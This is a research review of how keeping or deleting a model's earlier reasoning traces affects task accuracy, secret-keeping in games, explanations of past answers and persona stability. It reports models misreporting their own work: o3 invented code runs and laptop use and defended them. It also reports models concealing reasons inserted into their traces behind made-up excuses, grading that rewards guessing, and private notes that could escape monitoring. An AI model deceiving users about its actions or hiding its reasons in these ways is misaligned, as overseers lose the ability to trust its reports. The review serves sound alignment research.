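An old trace records what was true when the model wrote it, so it can go out of date. In the file task, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points where Qwen3-8B had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and at each one they added an announcement that locked the file. The retained notes were short remarks in the model's visible replies, not full traces, but the same problem can affect full traces.

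With the notes deleted and no new reasoning, the model moved the newly locked file in 10 of the 75 cases, compared with 31 when the notes were kept. The correct information was in the most recent message, but the model often acted on its own earlier remark. Notes that were still accurate helped. When a note said that a file was locked and nothing had changed, keeping the note reduced wrong moves from 19 to 3.

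New reasoning made the model more responsive to the announcement, but the model still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had changed before, and the model concluded that it was unlocked. In a side-by-side test, numbering the announcements and telling the model that each was a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13. Many of the mistakes therefore came from confusing similar events, and a harness can reduce this confusion by labeling each event.

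Mouseli and Moayedi tested how much a model relies on a trace by swapping traces between pairs of histories. The histories in each pair were identical except that one file started out locked in one and unlocked in the other. With its own trace, Qwen3-8B didn't move the locked file in any of the 114 pairs. With the trace written for the other history, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, compared with 45 when the file really was unlocked. When the trace was kept the same, changing the history changed the move in at most two pairs.

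These traces were for the current decision, and an older trace further back in the context probably has less influence. But the result shows that a model can follow plausible reasoning even when plain evidence in the same context contradicts it. That makes a wrong conclusion in an old trace more dangerous than a wrong fact in, say, a web page the model looked up.

A correct list of facts may not be an adequate replacement for a model's old reasoning traces. In a related test, the researchers put an accurate table of every file's lock and location right before the command. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B aimed 32% of its attempts at locked files, compared with 49% without the table and 6% with its own reasoning. The table listed which files were locked, but the model still had to connect that to what it was allowed to do. A summary that replaces old reasoning could fall short in the same way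 if it lists the facts but leaves out what follows from them.

### When old reasoning is worth keeping

Earlier reasoning helps most when it contains something the model needs and can't easily get from the rest of its context. Wisznia and colleagues found a large benefit from keeping it on HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They hid the paragraphs' titles and graded only the final answer. Deleting earlier reasoning lowered the four models' scores by between 9 and 23 percentage points, and a repeat with Qwen3-8B showed a similar loss. The study doesn't establish why, but one plausible reason is that the model's earlier reasoning notes how two paragraphs are connected, which nothing else in the context records.

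On ScienceWorld, the same researchers found no clear difference in success for four Qwen3 models. An agent there acts in a simulated world and sees the results, so the visible history already contains much of its progress. Consistent with both results, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* that old reasoning becomes easier to replace once its useful results exist somewhere else, such as in code, files or tool outputs. After an agent has written a function and the tests have passed, its reasoning about how to fix the function is mostly redundant, except for its reasons for rejecting other fixes, which code rarely records.

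When reasoning is deleted also matters, for the same reason. Deleting the coding agents' reasoning after two steps did little harm, probably because they had usually acted on it by then. The newest reasoning contains plans the agent hasn't yet acted on. Wang and colleagues also warn that a small deletion can disproportionately affect the total work, because it changes the agent's next action and everything after it.

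Old text from a finished task can hurt a model's performance on later tasks, even if all of it is true. Wisznia and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B several ScienceWorld tasks in a row. With its reasoning kept, the model solved 30 of 96 tasks when it started each one with a clean history, and 17 when it carried over everything from the previous tasks. With its reasoning deleted, it did slightly worse in both cases, solving 26 and 13, so most of the harm from the old history came from text other than the reasoning.

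None of this predicts the result for a particular model, but a developer can measure it. Li and colleagues suggest running 200 tasks with the old reasoning and 200 without, which takes about a day on two processors for the open-weight models they used. The uncertainty in the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE} = 100\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates as fractions and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of sessions. If both rates are about 0.4, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the 95% interval extends about 9.6 points either way. A test of this size would catch a collapse like Baichuan-M2-32B's but could easily miss a loss of 5 points. Smaller tests can also raise false alarms. In an early trial with 40 tasks, GLM-Z1-32B appeared to lose 10 points when its reasoning was deleted, and with the full 794 tasks the loss shrank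 to 1.3.

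## Remembering a hidden choice and explaining an earlier answer

Suppose a user asks a model to think of a word for a guessing game and keep it secret. The model picks "piano" in its trace and replies that it's ready. If the software then deletes the trace, the model has no other record of the word. When the first question arrives, it can read its reply that it was ready, but it can't look up which word it picked. It can still play by using any word that fits the visible clues.

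In two games of Twenty Questions, OpenAI's o4-mini convincingly appeared to remember a secret object, although it couldn't read its reasoning from earlier turns. According to summaries of that reasoning, it was considering a guitar on the first question, a paperclip on the third, and famous monuments on the fifth. At the end, it congratulated the user for guessing the Statue of Liberty. The user then replayed the first seven questions with the same answers and changed the eighth. This time the model gave the Golden Gate Bridge as the secret.

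Someone who saw only one of these games could easily believe the model had a single object in mind throughout. But deletion doesn't explain everything in them. When the user asked whether the object was a building, the model, according to the summary, settled on the Empire State Building and planned to answer yes, but it answered no. It still had that trace when it answered, so either the summary was wrong or the model didn't follow its own reasoning.

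### Why the visible conversation isn't enough

Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a model with only the public conversation can't reliably keep a secret and stay consistent with it. Let $H_{t-1}$ be the visible conversation before turn $t$, and $x_t$ the user's new message. The model's reply is

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

which means that the probability of each possible reply depends only on the visible text.

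In Hangman, the player guesses letters and the host shows where they occur in the secret word. Suppose a model is the host, the board shows "_ a _ e", and both "cake" and "lane" fit everything so far. The player guesses K. The model should fill in the third letter if the secret is "cake" and reject the guess if it's "lane". But the model sees only the visible conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it fills in the K with the same probability $p$ in both. It is right with probability $p$ if the word was "cake" and $1-p$ if it was "lane", and these can't both be 1. The model could write the word into the conversation to remember it, but the player would see it too.

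This argument assumes that the model could have picked either word. A model that always chose "cake" could work out its choice again on every turn and stay consistent, though players could eventually learn its habit. The argument also doesn't apply when the model can read its old traces. Baldelli and colleagues write that standard chat interfaces discard them, which fairly described early reasoning models but not several recent ones.

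A player may not notice that the model has forgotten. If every reply fits at least one remaining word, some word will fit the whole game at the end. To detect the problem, a tester has to ask what the model would have said if the game had gone differently.

### Three kinds of private memory

Baldelli and colleagues do this by copying the conversation after four turns. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal its secret. In each of the other copies, they ask whether the secret is a particular word. The five words they test all fit the clues, and one of them is the revealed word. The model passes if it confirms the revealed word and rejects the other four. It fails if it gave the secret away before the reveal.

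Guessing can pass this test occasionally. A model with no memory that confirmed every candidate with probability $q$ would pass with probability

$$q(1-q)^4$$

which is highest when $q$ is 1/5, at about 8%.

The researchers also used a second game, in which the model plays a patient with a secret illness and the player asks about symptoms, as a medical student might. They ran 50 games for each combination of game, model and memory design. They tested three designs that give the model private memory:

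- **Kept traces:** the model gets all its earlier reasoning back.
- **Optional note:** the model has a private note and tools for editing it, and decides when to use them.
- **Forced note:** the software makes the model update a private note on every turn, in a separate step from its visible reply.

The notes have sections for plans, facts and conclusions. The software adds the current note to the model's instructions on every turn, and the user never sees it. The researchers tried several ways of editing the notes. Rewriting the whole note each time generally worked best when updates were forced, and the table gives the percentage of games passed with that method.

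| Game and model | No private memory | Kept traces | Optional note | Forced note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3-235B | 12 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss-20b | 2 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
| Diagnosis, gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3-32B | 12 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
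| Diagnosis, Qwen3-235B | 14 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

Without private memory, the Hangman scores are about what guessing would produce. Keeping the traces raised them to between 82% and 98%, a far larger and more uniform benefit than retention usually gave in the task experiments. This is because nothing else in the conversation contains the secret, and a model can't recover an arbitrary choice by reasoning more. In the file-locking task of Mouseli and Moayedi, by contrast, a model without its old traces could make up for the loss with extra reasoning, writing about 8,300 characters a turn compared with 3,600 when it kept them.

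A short note can replace the traces if the model reliably writes the secret in it. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, while the kept traces were about ten times as long. But a model may not write down what it will need, even when it has somewhere to do so. Qwen3-32B passed only 12% of Hangman games when updating the note was optional, compared with 92% when it was forced.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested four existing memory systems, which passed between 0% and 14% of Hangman games. These systems are designed to store and retrieve what appears in the conversation, which never includes the secret word.

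The diagnosis scores are harder to interpret. With Mem0, one of the existing systems, gpt-oss-120b scored 50%, almost as high as the 54% it scored with its traces kept. This is probably because the symptoms sometimes made one illness the obvious choice, so a model with no memory of its decision could reach the same diagnosis in every copy. Qwen3-32B did badly with every design, often because it told the player what illness it had, which remembering the illness doesn't prevent.

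When the models lacked the secret, the smaller gpt-oss model usually rejected every candidate. In Hangman, the larger one often confirmed words that merely fit the board. Outside games, a user who asks a leading question about a model's earlier reasoning may get the same kind of agreement.

Other tasks need private state too. A model negotiating a price might decide the most it will pay without telling the seller, and a tutor might plan to withhold a hint until the student has tried twice. The study didn't test these tasks. Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge that private memory also makes a system less transparent, because the model can write things there that the user won't examine, and that the provider won't either without proper monitoring.

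### Goals that the model never stated

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025) tracked a model's secret choice throughout a guessing game. The researchers gave the model ten numbers, or ten things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower, and told it to choose one secretly. Another model asked it yes-or-no questions. After every turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so the question didn't affect the real game.

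The main measure, the drift rate, is the number of times the selected item changed divided by the number of turns. If a game lasts ten turns and the choice changes from panda to polar bear and back, the drift rate is 2/10, or 20%.

| Model | Drift, numbers | With reasoning | Drift, things | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | | 23% | |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38% | 54% | 38% | 27% |
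| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71% | 12% | 33% |

In nearly every game, the choice changed at least once. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning models drifted more in the simple number game because they overthought it. The figures offer little support for this, since Claude drifted less in that game with reasoning. The researchers also couldn't turn off random sampling for some of the reasoning models, and that alone could change the choice.

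A simpler explanation for much of the drift is that the models had no stored choice. DeepSeek's service, for example, drops earlier reasoning traces in ordinary chat, and the study doesn't describe any way of preserving them. A model that can't see its earlier choice has to choose again each time somebody asks, and each new question and answer may change which item seems most natural. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues report that models could keep to their target when it was explicitly in the context.

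Reasoning made DeepSeek's visible answers more consistent with each other. In the number game, contradictions fell from 81% of games without reasoning to 29% with it, even though the secret changed more often. That makes sense because a model that thinks carefully about the visible clues can avoid contradicting them without recovering its original choice.

The researchers also tried to train the problem away in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They penalized it whenever its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from the ones it gave at the start:

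$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, P_{\text{initial}}) + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the set of probabilities at turn $t$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $P_t$ is from the initial set, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the ordinary training error on the model's reports of its choice. With only the first term, drift fell from 37% to 14%, but the choice still changed at least once in 95% of games, and the visible answers contained contradictions in all of them. This training probably taught the model to make the same choice more predictably, which is useful but different from remembering an arbitrary one.

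### Explaining an answer after the trace is gone

A model asked "Why did you say that?" can be in the same position as in the guessing game. Its answer is still in the conversation, but the trace that led to it may not be. Without the trace, the model has to infer a reason if the visible reply doesn't give one.

A user gave o4-mini a puzzle about 20 villagers in a circle, where every seventh person steps out until one remains, and asked for only the number of the winner. The model correctly answered 3. When the user asked how, it said it had applied a formula "mentally" and hadn't written out the steps. In fact, it may have written out every step in its hidden trace, but it could no longer read that trace to check. DeepSeek-R1, which had put its working in the chat, could later quote the seventeenth round word for word.

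Even when the reasoning trace is available, a model's explanation of its earlier answer is new text written afterward. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this later computation uses whatever drove the original answer. If the explanation leaves out a known influence, the model may not have drawn on that influence when explaining, or it may have used it without mentioning it. Researchers can't tell which happened from a transcript, so they would have to examine the model's internals.

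People have a similar problem. Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that healthy people often give plausible reasons for their choices that aren't the real ones, as *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) recounts. Psychologists call this confabulation when the person believes the invented explanation. In patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, the hemisphere that handles language explained actions that the other one had started, without access to the cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) compares this with models' explanations of their answers. The comparison fits deleted reasoning traces quite well, because the part of the process that explains the action has no access to its cause, but it doesn't show that a model believes anything.

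A model that can't read its earlier reasoning could also be more likely to defend its mistakes. Some users have noticed that OpenAI's o-series models tend to do this, and have suggested that the models trust an earlier answer because they can tell that reasoning preceded it but can't inspect that reasoning. This is plausible, but a model might defend its answers for other reasons, including training that rewarded it for sounding confident.

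### The actions that o3 invented

The best-known evidence comes from Transluce, an AI research lab that tested a pre-release version of o3 in April 2025. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Transluce reported that o3 often described actions it couldn't have taken and defended them when questioned. For example, it claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. Transluce also found 71 instances of o3 claiming to have used an external laptop. Because Transluce was looking for invented actions, that count doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see the claim.

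Transluce hypothesized that the model has to guess how it reached earlier answers because its reasoning traces have been deleted. Suppose o3 gives a long number and the user then asks how it got that number. The model can see the number but not the reasoning that produced it. It says it ran some code, because that would be a normal way to get such a number. If the user objects that the number is wrong, the model has to explain a mistake in a process it made up.

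Transluce didn't test this hypothesis directly. The hypothesis can't explain a false claim in the model's first reply, when the trace is still in the context. It also doesn't explain why the model invents an action instead of saying that it can't see its earlier reasoning, so something else must make the invention more likely.

One candidate is training that rewards guessing. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and takes away $c$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ does better by guessing if

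$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess that is very unlikely to be right is worth making. If they lose a full point, the model should guess only when it's more likely than not to be right. The incentive to invent an action, such as running code, can be even stronger, because a grader that can't see whether the model ran any code may reward the claim for making the answer look well checked.

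Missing tools could also be responsible. A model that had a code tool during much of its training may have learned to write "I ran this and got..." because it was usually true then, and may keep writing it when it has no tool. This could explain the invented code runs, even on the first turn. It explains the mention of a laptop less well, unless the model mentions one to account for code it couldn't have run in the conversation.

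The laptop claim fits better with improvised role-play. Models learn from human writing, in which people run programs on laptops and take time to read things. In another conversation, o3 told a user that it had spent a weekend reading documents, when it had taken 36 seconds. Nobody was likely to believe this, and it's hard to see what the model would gain if they did, but a person might say something similar after the same task. However, a claim that doesn't fool a user may still have scored well with an automated grader during training.

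Transluce also found that OpenAI's o-series models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT-series models did. This is consistent with the deletion hypothesis, because only the o-series had traces to lose. But the o-series also had much more training that rewards correct results, and much of that training may have involved tools. The comparison therefore fits at least three of the explanations, which could all be partly right. Deletion could create a gap in the record, training could encourage the model to fill it, and human writing could be the source of the laptop detail.

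### Reasoning that the model didn't write

Deletion isn't the whole problem. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found that a model often doesn't explain itself truthfully even when it still has its trace. They asked three open-weight models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Then they added a one-sentence instruction to the trace to leave that item out, and let the model continue from there.

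The researchers used two kinds of reasons for leaving an item off a list. The plausible ones resembled a real editorial judgment, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The extreme ones were that the model hated humans and Einstein was human. After the model produced its list, the researchers asked why the item was missing. They ran each of 50 list questions 100 times per model with each kind of reason.

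| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item appeared, no insertion | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Item appeared, plausible reason inserted | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Item appeared, extreme reason inserted | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model gave the plausible reason when asked | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model gave the extreme reason when asked | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

The traces clearly affected the answers, but the models' explanations were much less reliable, particularly for the extreme reasons. A model might claim that it left Einstein out to cover a wider range of fields, or because his main work came too early in the century. These explanations were invented, since the same model almost always included him when its trace was unaltered.

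The models seem to have treated the inserted text as their own. In a small comparison with R1, the researchers put the same instruction to omit Abraham Lincoln in three places. When it was in the user's message, the model attributed the omission to the user and said so when asked. When it was in the system instructions, the trace referred to a constraint in "the assistant's think section". When it was in the trace, the model continued in the first person and called the omission "my own decision". The inserted text already contained that phrase, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The difference between the three cases is more informative, because only the instruction's location changed.

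The models could apparently still read the altered traces when they had to explain themselves. In one of R1's follow-up traces, the model recalls leaving Einstein out because of its resentment toward humanity, decides that it can't reveal this, and plans a respectable explanation. The rare admissions also suggest that the models could read the traces, because nobody could infer a hatred of humans from an ordinary list of scientists. This failure differs from the one Transluce proposed for o3, because R1 had access to its earlier reason and gave a different one.

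The setup probably encouraged the models to conceal the reason. In the sample conversations, the system instructions told the model that its trace was private and that users couldn't see it without the model's permission. A model that kept the trace private may have been following those instructions, although they didn't require it to make up a reason. Safety training also discourages models from repeating anything like the extreme text. All three models disclosed the plausible reasons more often, and Qwen3-235B did so most of the time. Models asked about ordinary, harmless decisions might disclose their reasons more often than the headline result suggests.

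R1's disclosure rates may also be too low. Hao and colleagues describe asking the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but they also report a follow-up for all 30,000 altered traces. If they asked every time, many of the questions were about lists that still contained the item, so R1 had no omission to explain. With plausible reasons, the item was missing from 56.4% of R1's lists, so the disclosure rate for those lists could be as high as 35.3/56.4, or about 63%. The same correction raises R1's rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to about 7%, so the main finding still holds.

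Another model judged whether each explanation disclosed the reason, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 93.6% of a sample of 500. The researchers then looked at Qwen3-8B's activations while it was giving false explanations and found patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. They emphasize the highest correlations among the list items, which reach 0.56 for flattery. To link these patterns to concealment, one would want to see that they're weaker when the same model explains itself truthfully.

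### Comparing explanations with and without the trace

No published study seems to have compared how a model explains its earlier answers when its reasoning traces are kept and when they are deleted. Li and colleagues note that faithfulness experiments have worked within a single turn and left out the accumulated history. The hint tests, for example, check whether a trace mentions an influence while the model is answering, not whether the model can report that influence later.

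Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment on an open-weight model. They would first collect pairs of runs in which the model gave the same short answer for different reasons. For example, when asked to choose between Seville and Porto for a summer trip, the model might reply only "Porto" in both runs, but choose it in one because it's cheaper and in the other because it's cooler. They would then ask the model "Why Porto?" with the trace from the same run, with no trace, and with the trace from the other run. The last condition borrows Mouseli and Moayedi's idea of swapping traces.

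Without the trace, the model would still be right some of the time, because it could guess the more common reason. The useful measure is therefore the difference

$$\Delta_{\text{explain}} = E_{\text{kept}} - E_{\text{deleted}}$$

where $E$ is the share of explanations that match the reason in the original trace. If the model gave the other run's reason when it received the other run's trace, that would show that it was reading the trace and not simply finding the same reason again. With 400 conversations in each condition and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 7 points either way, small enough to detect a substantial effect.

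The researchers would also need to vary whether the model can reason before it explains. New reasoning might help it recover its original reason, or might let it plan a better excuse, as R1 did. They would also need to check that the reason in the trace influenced the choice. If the trace gives weather as the reason for choosing Porto, they could make the two cities equally hot and see whether the model still chooses Porto. Without this check, a high score might only show that the model can accurately repeat an unfaithful trace.

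Testing the explanations for o3's behavior would require a second comparison, with and without a working code tool. If deleted traces were the main cause, keeping them should reduce invented actions on later turns but not in the first reply. If the cause was a missing tool, supplying one should reduce invented actions on every turn. Outsiders can't run this test on o3 because it didn't receive its reasoning from earlier turns. They could run it on GPT-5.6, although a newer model may not invent actions often enough to give a clear result.

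The scoring has to allow for honest ignorance. If a model has lost its trace and replies that it can't see why it chose Porto, the reply is truthful, even though it explains nothing. Counting it as a failure would repeat the mistake of a grader that gives no credit for "I don't know". The researchers should record truthful explanations, false explanations and admissions of ignorance separately, because a developer could train a model to admit ignorance more often even on a service that still deletes traces.

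## Whether access to past reasoning makes a persona more stable

A persona is the character a model presents across a conversation, including its values and manner. A model that can read its earlier reasoning traces might keep the same aims, reasons and manner for longer than the same model without them. A visible reply often gives only a decision, while the trace may also contain the model's aims and its reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The model could recover these by rereading the trace, as a person can by rereading a diary.

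There is much less evidence on this question than on task performance or hidden choices. No published study seems to have directly tested whether access to past reasoning makes a persona more stable, and hardly anyone has argued for that specific claim. The closest statement is a design rule from Letta, a company that makes AI agents with long-term memory, that an agent should treat historical traces as its own experience and not as "someone else". The rule sets a goal but is not evidence that rereading achieves it, and those traces may include much more than reasoning.

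Luo and colleagues, whose guessing games showed models changing their secret choices, make the related argument that a model has no genuine personality if it secretly changes its objectives, however coherent its replies seem. But they left memory mechanisms to future work.

### What might stay the same

A persona can be stable in its style, its values or its commitments. A model tutoring a student in chemistry has a stable style if it keeps its dry humor for fifty turns, and stable values if it keeps putting the student's understanding ahead of finishing quickly. It has a stable commitment if it sticks to its private plan to withhold a hint until the student has tried twice. The tutor could easily keep its humor and forget its plan. Natangelo (2025) makes similar distinctions in a proposed "Narrative Continuity Test", which has separate requirements for memory, goals, style and role.

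Keeping reasoning traces clearly helps a model maintain private commitments, since models that kept theirs usually remembered the secret word in Hangman. This is little evidence that a model's values stay stable, because a model can remember a word and still become ruder or less honest.

A claim about lasting identity is stronger still, and it isn't clear what would have to last. *The Artificial Self* lists several candidates, including the weights, the persona, a single conversation, and a whole family of models. Rereading old traces could connect the turns of one conversation, but not that conversation to the thousands of others the same weights are producing.

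### Two accounts of where a persona comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out Anthropic's version of the idea that an AI assistant is a character. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters, so it has to learn how they think and talk. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant.

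The context can still influence that character. In one example, researchers began Claude Opus 4's trace with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips", then gave an ordinary visible answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. They think the model got it from familiar stories about dangerous AIs.

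They don't discuss rereading old traces, but the extension is natural. An old trace would be more evidence of which character is speaking. Suppose there are only two possibilities, a careful character $A$ and a careless one $B$. If $v$ is everything else in the context and $r$ is the old trace, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid v, r)}{P(B \mid v, r)} = \frac{P(A \mid v)}{P(B \mid v)} \times \frac{P(r \mid A, v)}{P(r \mid B, v)}$$

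If the other text makes the careful character 90% likely, and that character is three times as likely as the alternatives to write the trace, the probability of the careful character rises to about 96%.

However, the model wrote the trace itself, so the trace won't always point toward the careful character. Suppose the careful character writes a careful trace 75% of the time and the careless one does so 25% of the time. The model then writes a careful trace 70% of the time, which raises the careful character's probability from 90% to 96%. The other 30% of the time, it writes a careless trace, which lowers that probability to 75%. The average is still 90%. In this idealized case, rereading makes each conversation settle more firmly on one character without making the right character more likely overall.

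On the other account, the weights, the visible messages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) already fix the persona, so one character is far more likely than the others even without the trace. If the careful character is 99.9% likely without it, the same evidence raises that only to 99.97%. This account is compatible with *On the functional self of LLMs*, which suggests that models seem to internalize persistent beliefs and values related to the assistant persona but distinct from it.

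*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence for the second account. Models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire in 50 separate runs per setup. For five of the six models, scores typically varied by only 2–4% between runs, and 30% of question-setup combinations gave the same score every time. Separate runs share the weights and the prompt but no history, so these models didn't need earlier reasoning traces to produce the same character again. But a detailed patient description specifies more of a character than most system prompts do, and a questionnaire measures only part of that character.

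The default Assistant may be less clearly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that the Assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from its training data. Earlier reasoning traces would matter more for such a character because the prompt specifies less about it.

The selection account also doesn't fully explain traces. Marks and colleagues say it's unclear whether a model treats its trace as the Assistant's thoughts or as a computation that helps it write the Assistant's lines. In the second case, an old trace would be poor evidence about the Assistant's character, just as an author's plot notes may not sound like the hero.

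### Following persona directions through a trace

Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for personas in the activations of four open-weight models as they reasoned, in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*. They defined eight personas, including a planner, an explorer, a verifier and an "arbiter" that commits to an answer. To find a direction for each persona, they took the difference between the average activations under prompts that encouraged its behavior and under prompts that discouraged it, much as in the yes-or-no test described earlier. They then tracked how far the activations pointed in each direction from token to token.

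On average, the direction for interpreting the problem was strongest at the start of a response, and the arbiter's direction was strongest at the end. That order makes sense, but the activations matched the text only weakly at the level of individual paragraphs. Another model labeled each paragraph with one persona, and the researchers checked how highly the activations ranked that persona. A perfect score is 1, and random ranking scores 0.34. The activations scored between 0.35 and 0.54, and in two of the four models they did worse than ranking the personas by how common they were.

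The directions could help predict whether an answer was correct, but they didn't clearly outperform random directions. Herrmann and colleagues also strengthened or weakened particular personas at particular points. Accuracy rose by 0.8, 2.2 and 4.4 percentage points in three models and fell by 14.5 points in the fourth. Each model answered 504 questions, so the smallest gain is about four questions, and they give no estimates of statistical significance. They acknowledge that they relied on a model's labels, used only English multiple-choice questions, and chose the intervention settings using a different set of personas.

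These "personas" are tasks within a piece of reasoning, such as planning, exploring and verifying, and a tutor with a perfectly stable character would still do all three. The experiment also used single questions, so there were no earlier turns to reread, and Herrmann and colleagues warn against taking their terms as evidence of distinct identities. Researchers could still use the study's method to test the persona hypothesis by tracking other directions, such as one for warmth or honesty, across a long conversation.

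### How personas drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a jester, and found the direction in the activations that separates the default Assistant from the average role. The models stayed near the Assistant end during coding and other well-defined tasks, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Preventing the activations from moving too far along this direction reduced harmful responses without reducing the models' capabilities.

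Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its persona. This counts against the strongest version of the second account, that the persona is already fixed. But the subject matter drove the drift in these conversations, and nothing shows that access to earlier reasoning would have prevented it.

Persona drift can also happen fairly quickly. *Attractor States* cites a finding of significant drift when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself for eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. If so, keeping traces could make drift worse, because they lengthen the conversation. In the 20-turn session used earlier to calculate costs, the model wrote 36,000 tokens including its traces and 6,000 excluding them. A 500-token system prompt would make up 1.4% of the text if the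 traces were kept and 7.7% if they weren't. These percentages don't measure the prompt's influence, since attention isn't spread evenly over the text.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of real work sessions, *ContextEcho*. They copied long coding-agent sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question. For comparison, they replaced the history with meaningless filler of the same length. A model that said it had no preferences after the filler might name Python as its favorite language after the real session.

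Judge models scored the replies from 0 to 3 for how well they kept the usual assistant manner. In one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower with the real history. Claude had produced that history, so many of the models were reading another model's work. Across all 57 sessions, the average drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was only 0.165 points, and the judges disagreed about whether scores fell or rose. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain.

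Several of the other results are relevant to old traces. The drift was already present at the first checkpoint and didn't grow. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only 0.03 points. Shuffled histories and histories from unrelated sessions shifted the model's manner about as much as its real history did. This weakens the diary comparison, because a stranger's diary would apparently have the same effect. However, Ding and colleagues compared real history with filler, not histories with and without reasoning traces.

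A reminder of about 78 tokens could restore the model's usual manner, which seems far more efficient than keeping thousands of tokens of reasoning. But the reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer that scored highest on some of the questions. The result is weaker evidence that a reminder could restore values or a half-finished plan.

A model's self-reports can miss drift in its persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly marked personas described themselves almost identically at turns 6 and 18, with scores changing by 0.2 points on average, but observers' ratings of how strongly they expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format. Self-reports did change in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients*, where four of five models reported more severe symptoms after nine neutral exchanges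 than at the start. Values also depend on context. In *Stick to your Role!* (2024), models played characters in conversations on different topics, and the values they expressed afterwards were less stable than people's.

### Whether reasoning helps a model stay in character

In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) asked 17 models to play characters with and without reasoning first. Reasoning was more likely to lower scores on four of the six benchmarks and raised them on the other two. In one example, someone tells the pirate Jack Sparrow that his boat has been stolen. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo replied that it was "temporarily misplaced", which the researchers thought was more in character than its reply with reasoning.

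The researchers blamed the formal, orderly style of reasoning and a loss of focus on the role. The models they studied are old, and the study concerns reasoning before the current reply, not rereading it later. But the point about style probably also matters when a model's past reasoning is kept. If a developer applies character training only to the answers, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that rereads its reasoning sees a lot of text in a style the developer never intended for the persona.

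Keeping old traces could therefore help preserve a persona's values while harming its style. The tutor's old trace might contain a good reason for making the student work through a problem, but in prose with none of the tutor's humor. In the dialogue experiment, keeping traces in ordinary chat slightly lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's scores for emotional support. This is a small hint of harm, but the scores measured how well the model comforted someone, not whether it stayed in character.

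### How rereading could entrench a bad persona

Stability is only good if the persona is worth keeping. *The Artificial Self* argues that a stable bad identity is generally worse than uncertainty among several good ones.

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied how earlier behavior in a conversation, such as making up facts, affects later replies. They modeled conversations as Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current one. If a model in a bad state has probability $p$ of staying there for the next reply, the bad spell lasts on average

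$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

replies. Suppose keeping old traces raised $p$ from 0.5 to 0.8. The average spell would grow from two replies to five. Those numbers are invented, and the study concerns conversational history in general, so nobody knows how much reasoning traces would add.

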